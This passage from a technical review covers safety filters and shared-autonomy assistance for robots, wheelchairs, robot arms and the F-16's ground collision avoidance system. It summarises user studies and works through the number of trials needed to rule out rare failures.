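Designers can also leave the network unverified and check its decisions while the robot is running. Before passing a command, the computer simulates the robot carrying it out and then following its fallback strategy. If the simulated robot stops safely, even with an allowance for errors in the model, the command passes. Otherwise the robot carries out the last fallback that passed the check. A poor network makes the robot stop too often but doesn't make it crash, as long as the simulation and its error allowance are right.

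A filter can guard against mistakes in learned behaviour as well as mistakes by a user. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine a barrier function with IRL in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*. They want non-roboticists to be able to teach robots new tasks, and argue that current methods for learning from demonstrations do not explicitly produce safe behaviour.

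### Filtering a robot arm after blending

Since a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe, Guler and colleagues apply the filter after blending. The person and the assistant each propose a position and orientation for the robot's hand. The system blends the proposals, giving the assistant less weight the more they differ, and passes the result to an inverse kinematics program, which computes the joint angles. An arm with seven joints can usually reach the same hand position in many ways, so the program can also move the elbow away from a shelf while keeping the hand on course.

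The BarrierIK program looks for joint angles that follow the blended command closely and move the arm smoothly. For each obstacle, the margin h is the shortest distance to any part of the arm, minus a safety distance. In each step, h may shrink by at most the sum of a term proportional to h and a term proportional to h³, so the arm can move much more freely when it is far from obstacles. If h is negative, the arm is too close, and the same formula requires it to move away. The program merges the conditions for all the obstacles into a single smooth condition that is slightly stricter than the strictest of them.

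Guler and colleagues compared BarrierIK with a version that ignores obstacles and another that adds a penalty for being close to them. In 40 simulated trials, the arm followed a fixed path without a human operator. In one scene, the hand passed through four openings in a shelf-like frame, on a path designed to cut slightly into the edges. In the other, the hand turned in place while three cylinders moved around it at up to 2.5 cm/s. The table gives averages per trial. Jerk is how quickly the joints' acceleration changes, in rad/s³.

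| Method | Collisions, shelf | Collisions, moving obstacles | Joint jerk, shelf | Joint jerk, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles ignored | 44.1 | 13.4 | 48 | 46 |
| Penalty | 19.3 | 1.6 | 57 | 34 |
| BarrierIK | 16.8 | 2.1 | 66 | 54 |

In both scenes, the arm spent much less time in contact with obstacles under BarrierIK than under the penalty method, and the contacts were shallower. BarrierIK did not clearly reduce the number of collisions. With moving obstacles the average was slightly higher, though the count varied a lot between trials. BarrierIK also made the arm's motion jerkier. It added negligible computation, producing 98 solutions per second compared with 99 for the penalty method.

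Ideally, a method with a hard safety constraint would have no collisions. Guler and colleagues describe BarrierIK's guarantee as approximate because the solver replaces the curved constraint with a straight-line approximation and satisfies it only to within a numerical tolerance, the arm moves in discrete steps, and the method ignores how fast obstacles are moving. The proof for the wheelchair and the wall required the rule to hold exactly at every step, but in BarrierIK it holds only approximately.

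### Hard rules and learned preferences

One system can combine a filter and IRL, with each handling a different part of the task. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas, 2018) splits a robot's task into hard and soft formulas. The hard ones include safety rules, such as avoiding a certain room. The soft ones describe performance, such as patrolling extra offices or staying out of a corridor where possible. The two are separate because the robot knows its surroundings only partly, and some of the task may turn out to be impossible. The robot may then relax the soft part but never the hard part.

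Their program combines a map of the building with an automaton for each formula, and looks for the plan with the lowest cost:

cost = travel + β × violation of the soft task + violation of the hard task.

Violating the hard task has infinite cost, so no reduction in travel can outweigh it, whereas a large enough reduction could outweigh the finite collision penalties in a learned cost function. The robot learns β, the weight on the soft task, from the operator.

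The program also finds every state from which the hard task has become impossible, much as a shield does. The robot's velocity is

robot's own velocity + κ × velocity the operator commands,

where κ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the robot approaches a place belonging to such a state. For example, with a safety distance of 0.5 metres and a buffer of 1 metre, κ is 1 at 1.5 metres, 0.5 at 1 metre, 0.065 at 0.75 metres and 0 at 0.5 metres. At the boundary, the operator has no influence and the robot's own controller moves it away. Guo and colleagues prove that the robot therefore stays out of these places whatever the operator does, provided that its own controller points away from the boundary and it can change velocity instantly. Unlike a barrier filter, κ also weakens harmless commands, so an operator who tries to back away from the forbidden room at 0.75 metres has hardly any effect.

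The theorem covers only the places the robot must avoid. A hard task may also include "always eventually" requirements, such as repeated deliveries, and Guo and colleagues aim to satisfy the whole hard task for all possible human inputs. But far from any forbidden place, κ is 1, and an operator who exactly cancelled the robot's own motion could hold it in a corridor forever. The deliveries therefore depend on the operator stopping at some point. That assumption is reasonable in their setting, where the operator intervenes only occasionally.

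Whenever the operator steers the robot through several rooms, the program looks for a β that would make this route the best plan. β falls if the route violates the soft task more than the robot's own plan would have, and rises if the route violates it less. Suppose using a corridor counts as a violation of 1 and the detour around it is 20 metres longer. The robot takes the detour as long as β is above 20.

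In a simulated office measuring 100 by 45 metres, a robot had to make deliveries, never enter room 5, and avoid corridor 4 if possible. With β initially set to 30, it took a long way round. After the operator drove it through the corridor, β fell to 16.35 and the new plan used the corridor. When the operator later steered towards room 5, the operator's influence dropped towards zero and the robot continued its deliveries. The combined model had only 312 states and took 0.2 seconds to build.

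In a test with a real robot, the hard task was to keep visiting a corridor and one office, and the soft task was to visit two more offices. The operator drove the robot to one of the extra offices and back in 78 seconds, and the robot then added both extra offices to its rounds. A single β can express how much the soft task matters as a whole, but not that the operator cares about only one of the two offices. The robot would also treat an operator's wrong turn as a preference. Because β affects only the soft task, such errors can waste time but cannot send the robot into a forbidden room.

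Guo and colleagues combine learning from a person's inputs with a formal guarantee, although their learned model is very simple. They demonstrate the system in two simulated cases and one experiment, but give no data on how well different people work with it.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force has used a last-resort filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on the F-16 for more than a decade. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the path touches the terrain profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear of the ground. This works even if the pilot has lost consciousness. Predicting a path takes far less computation than finding every safe state of a fighter jet.

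The pull-up must be timed precisely. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses about 130 metres of height during a 5 G pull-up, not counting the height lost while rolling upright. Because it descends 100 metres every second, starting the pull-up a second too late causes a crash, while starting a second too early takes away 100 metres that a pilot may need for an attack run.

The system's designers gave priority to not interfering with the pilot. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* describes three top-level requirements and ranks avoiding the ground last. If the system cannot confirm that the danger is real and that intervening would make things safer, it does nothing, because constant needless pull-ups could endanger pilots by distracting or disorienting them. A filter with a safety proof must instead intervene whenever it cannot show that a command is safe. The F-16 system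 therefore offers no formal guarantee, and the case for it rests on testing and its record.

Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If these were independent trials, the failure rate under the test conditions would be below 0.18% with 95% confidence. *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* (Wetsig, Air Force Research Laboratory) credits the collision avoidance system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots since 2014, most recently in July 2020. An outside report, *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* (EurAsian Times), gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

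The system does not cover collisions with other aircraft. The laboratory has flight-tested an extended version that does, but according to Wetsig, fielding it requires a fast, encrypted data link between the aircraft. The F-35 has had the original system since 2019, and captions in Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) mention an ongoing expansion and upgrade for the F-16.

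A wheelchair's designers need not adopt the F-16's priorities. Unlike an aircraft, a wheelchair can usually stop when it is unclear whether a command is safe, so a needless intervention typically just delays and annoys the user. But if this happens often, the user may switch the filter off.

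## Trying the system with people

Designers cannot prove whether users will switch a filter off or push against an assistant that saves them time. They have to test the system with people, and the results depend on what they measure.

### What to measure

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success. Guler and colleagues tested BarrierIK, their filter for a robot arm, in virtual reality, where users had to put three cubes in a basket. A trial counted as a success if it took no more than three minutes and involved no more than five collisions. Most versions of the system succeeded in about 80% of trials, but the arm may have hit obstacles in some of those trials.

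The units used to report failures also matter. In their racing study, Oh and colleagues counted departures from the track per minute of driving, but collisions per minute spent within 3 metres of another car, because cars can collide only when they are close together.

Completion times can mislead if they cover only successful trials. In the virtual-reality study, the version that combined assistance with a penalty for being close to obstacles seemed fastest but had the lowest success rate. Guler and colleagues attribute its apparent speed to the fact that failed trials were left out.

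Researchers measure users' effort by adding up how far they move the joystick. For a robot arm, they may also count mode switches. A two-axis joystick controls only two of the arm's movements at a time, so the user must press a button to change from, say, moving the hand to turning it.

The size of a correction is the difference between what the user commanded and what the robot did. In the racing study, steering, throttle and brake each range from −1 to 1, and the correction is the straight-line distance between the driver's three numbers and the filter's. Reducing the throttle from 1 to 0.5 is a correction of 0.5. Switching from full throttle and no brake to full brake and no throttle is a correction of 2.83. Chen and colleagues measure only the difference in direction. Their disagreement score is 0 if the person's and the robot's commands always point the same way, 1 if they are at right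 angles, and 2 if they are opposite.

Researchers have to ask participants how much control they felt and how satisfied they were. Oh and colleagues used two statements for each topic, one positive and one negative, to check whether the answers matched. The answers about control scored 0.72 for consistency, just above the common minimum of 0.7. The answers about whether the assistant was predictable scored only 0.18, so the study's findings on predictability deserve little weight.

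### When faster help is less popular

All ten participants in Javdani and colleagues' grasping experiment had experience in robotics. They were faster with hindsight optimization than with predict-then-blend (p = 0.006) and gave less joystick input (p = 0.021). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

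Even so, users leaned towards blending, though not significantly. Their average preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), where 4 was neutral. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) adds that users felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007). Users noticed that hindsight optimization was quicker. One got faster with practice but still disliked the feeling that the system had "a mind of its own".

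The 2017 paper also describes a larger study with a harder task. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed the results of 22. Each person used a joystick and a commercial assistive arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food, five times with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full automation, in which the program chose the bite.

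Hindsight optimization had a higher success rate than direct control (p = 0.021) and blending (p = 0.0498), and it was faster than both. Blending was not significantly better than direct control in success rate, time or mode switches. People felt significantly less in control with each increase in automation, but this time they ranked hindsight optimization above blending (p = 0.006).

Javdani and colleagues attribute the reversal to when the help arrived. The feeding task began with its most tedious part, turning the fork to point down, which took several mode switches. The blending program gave no help until its confidence in a prediction of the user's chosen bite was high enough, which took 29.4 seconds on average. With hindsight optimization, the whole movement took only 18.5 seconds. In the grasping task, the hand needed little turning, and blending handled it near the object. This explanation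 is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their robots, controls and participants, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

In the feeding study, when the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, hindsight optimization kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it. Full automation was fastest, but some people disliked it because they couldn't choose their food. People also judged its misses more harshly than their own. Five of the eight who missed a bite under full automation blamed the algorithm, while only two of the 19 who missed one under direct control commented on their own performance.

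In a third experiment, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. Hindsight optimization chose which box the robot should stamp next, based on where the person seemed to be going. A collision meant that the person's hand and the robot's came within 8 cm of each other. Among the 26 people in the analysis, nobody had a collision with this method, compared with 8 people when the robot predicted a single goal and committed to it, and 12 when it stamped the boxes in a fixed order. Hindsight optimization was the slowest, taking 65.9 seconds on average, compared with 60.6 for the single-goal method and 58.6 for the fixed order. People's ratings depended on whether they had experienced a collision (p = 0.018), but the method had no detectable effect on them. This suggests that users value safety once they notice its absence.

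### Studies with disabled users

Engineers design many of these arms for people with disabilities, but most participants in these experiments were able-bodied. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) provides early evidence from people with spinal cord injuries. According to the University of Central Florida, whose laboratory ran the study, ten people trained and tested with a wheelchair-mounted arm for three weeks. They did pick-and-place tasks, either steering the arm manually or supervising it in an autonomous mode.

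Javdani and colleagues cite this study as one in which users preferred more control and completion times were indistinguishable. The preference makes sense, because automation that saves no time gives users little reason to give up control. But with only ten people in two groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference in time.

One response to such differences in taste is to let users set the amount of help themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how much help they got in controlling a robotic arm. All of them settled on a level, which shows that people can make the choice, though the level that feels right may not be the safest.

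Results from able-bodied volunteers may not carry over to the intended users. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) compares eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people on everyday tasks. One aim is to find out whether developers need data from each individual, which the wheelchair proof already requires.

### Gentle corrections and abrupt ones

In the largest of these studies, by Oh and colleagues, 83 unpaid volunteers drove a simulated race car. During the main ten-minute session, 29 people drove with the smooth barrier filter, 29 with the last-resort filter that takes over at the edge of the safe set, and 25 with no filter. The groups had similar driving experience, and participants knew only that they might receive help. Each person also drove for five minutes without help before and after this session.

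Drivers had almost no failures with the smooth filter, significantly fewer than without a filter. They also had fewer failures with it than with the last-resort filter, but that difference was not significant. None of the differences in collisions were significant. Oh and colleagues suggest that unassisted drivers may have had few collisions partly because they overtook too fast and left the track instead.

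The smooth filter acted more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of the time versus 19.7%), but its average correction was smaller (0.184 versus 0.305). The paper is not entirely clear about whether these averages include time when the filters were inactive. Its graphs suggest that they do, in which case the average correction while active was about 0.61 for the smooth filter and 1.55 for the last-resort filter. Otherwise, the two filters changed the drivers' inputs by nearly the same total amount, and the smooth filter just spread its changes over more of the session.

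Drivers felt significantly more in control with the smooth filter than with the last-resort filter, and they were more satisfied than with either the last-resort filter or no filter. Intervening more often therefore doesn't have to make people feel less in control, if each correction is small and gradual.

Oh and colleagues also conclude that the smooth filter did not reduce how much control people felt they had, compared with no filter. The evidence for this is weaker because they only found no significant difference. The unassisted group rated their control highest on average, and a study with 25 to 29 people per group can miss a modest loss.

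The unassisted drivers also rated their "AI Assistant", although they had none. They trusted it significantly less than the drivers with the smooth filter trusted theirs. Drivers with the last-resort filter, which did work, did not trust it significantly more than the unassisted drivers trusted their nonexistent assistant. Without this control group, the researchers could have mistaken general goodwill towards AI help for a response to the filter.

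In the final session, when no one had help, both groups that had used a filter drove slower laps than before, while the unassisted group kept improving. This was not significant either, but Oh and colleagues suggest that drivers may have come to rely on the filter. Twenty minutes of driving cannot show how such reliance would develop over months.

The result also depends on how the designers tuned the filter. They let the car use at most 30% of its safety margin in one step, a value they chose after trying the filter themselves. In later tests with a program driving instead of a person, stricter limits made the ride smoother but changed the driver's inputs more. A setting that suits racing drivers may therefore annoy someone who wants a wheelchair to follow the joystick closely.

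### Knowing what the robot will do

In Guler and colleagues' virtual-reality study, ten people each made five attempts with six versions of the system. The versions combined three ways of handling obstacles (ignoring them, a penalty, and the BarrierIK filter) with and without assistance towards the goal. Without the filter, assistance tended to increase the number of collisions. Adding the filter reduced collisions, but the version with the filter and no assistance had the fewest.

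Some of the ten participants liked the plain version best, with neither assistance nor obstacle avoidance, while others preferred assistance with the filter. Guler and colleagues think the first group valued predictability and the second valued consistent guidance. The paper's abstract reports an overall preference for filtered assistance, which somewhat overstates how much the participants agreed. None of the differences in the combined workload and usability score were significant.

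Belsare and colleagues also studied predictability, testing whether showing users the robot's predicted goal makes assistance easier to work with. Their 25 participants placed groceries on shelves and sorted recycling from a more cluttered table. Each person used direct control, assistance without feedback, and four versions of assistance that showed or announced either the predicted goal alone or the probabilities of several candidate goals.

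All four kinds of feedback made the program's predicted goal match the user's real goal more of the time. They also reduced how often the prediction changed during a trial, which the researchers used as their measure of corrections. After each task, people chose their favourite version.

| Favourite version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 1 | 2 |
| Assistance without feedback | 2 | 1 |
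| Voice, predicted goal only | 3 | 4 |
| Voice, probabilities | 0 | 2 |
| Screen, predicted goal only | 6 | 12 |
| Screen, probabilities | 13 | 4 |

In both tasks, 22 of the 25 people chose a version with feedback. Most liked to see the probabilities when there were few objects, but in the cluttered scene they preferred a single box around the predicted target. Trust increased significantly in only one of the eight comparisons with silent assistance. That increase was for the single box in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale.

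Chen and colleagues found something similar when the arm conveyed its prediction through resistance. Ordinary blending did not noticeably reduce disagreement between twelve users and the robot, and it did worse than no assistance when users repeatedly changed their minds. Adding resistance reduced disagreement, and ten of the twelve users preferred this version. But resistance also guides the user's hand, so the study cannot separate the benefit of knowing the robot's intention from the benefit of extra help.

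### Does a small deviation feel like control?

Strategy repair is meant to keep the deviation δ small, but none of the studies described here tests whether a small δ makes people feel in control. The closest evidence comes from the racing study, where drivers felt more in control with the filter that made smaller corrections. But the two filters also differed in how early and how abruptly they acted, and Oh and colleagues did not test whether differences in correction size between drivers predicted how much in control they felt.

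δ may not predict how the robot feels to drive. In the five-state example, robots with the same δ departed from 21% to 50% of the user's commands. δ is also the largest difference in any state, so one strong correction in a state the user never visits can make it large without affecting how the robot feels.

Designers could test whether δ tracks how much control people feel they have by giving them several versions of the system with the same δ but different shares of control. If felt control falls as the robot departs from more commands, then δ is the wrong measure, and designers should limit departures from commands instead. Even a perfect measure of felt control would not show which assistance people want. Users in the feeding study preferred hindsight optimization to blending, although they felt less in control with it.

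### How many trials a rare failure takes

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05 when p is 0.01:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1.

The designers therefore need 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need 473 in total to support the same claim. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

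If a wheelchair user makes four trips a day, it would take about 4,370 trips without a failure, or three years of that person's travel, to show with 95% confidence that failures happen at most once a year.

The studies described here are much too small to support such claims. If all the repeated grasps in the experiment of Javdani and colleagues succeeded, each method failed in 2 of 32 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18%. In the gift-wrapping study, 26 people had no collision, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. People used the smooth racing filter for 290 minutes in the main session, so even if it had never failed, the data could not have ruled out one failure every 100 minutes.

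These calculations treat the trials as independent, but repeated trials by the same person are not. Suppose one user in ten has a tremor that confuses the assistant. A study of ten people has a 35% chance of including no such user, however many trials each person completes. A study needs 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Designers who need to rule out rare failures therefore need either many users as well as many trials, or a proof that doesn't depend on who is steering.

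### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here compares assistance computed from a temporal-logic specification with IRL-based assistance on the same task. The wheelchair study reports on one participant, who steered again with the finished assistance, and the drone study evaluates its assistance by computation. The trials of hindsight optimization compare it with blending, direct control and automation, but not with a synthesized strategy. Anyone who claims that one approach serves users better is therefore comparing results from different robots, tasks and people.

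A direct comparison would need a task small enough for synthesis, such as crossing a room with one moving obstacle. Each person would drive without help, with hindsight optimization and with the repaired strategy, in random order. The two assistants should have the same information. If the specification names the exit, hindsight optimization should be given the destination, and if the repaired strategy uses a model of the obstacle, hindsight optimization should be given that model and a penalty for collisions. A fourth version, with a safety filter added to hindsight optimization, would show how much of any safety difference comes from the filter alone.

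The size of the study would depend on the difference it is meant to detect. The designers need about 250 independent trips per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 75% and 85% at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 2,300 per method for the same chance of distinguishing collision rates of 1% and 2%. If 25 people each made ten trips with each method, the study could detect the first difference as long as repeated trips by the same person were nearly independent, but it would probably miss the second.
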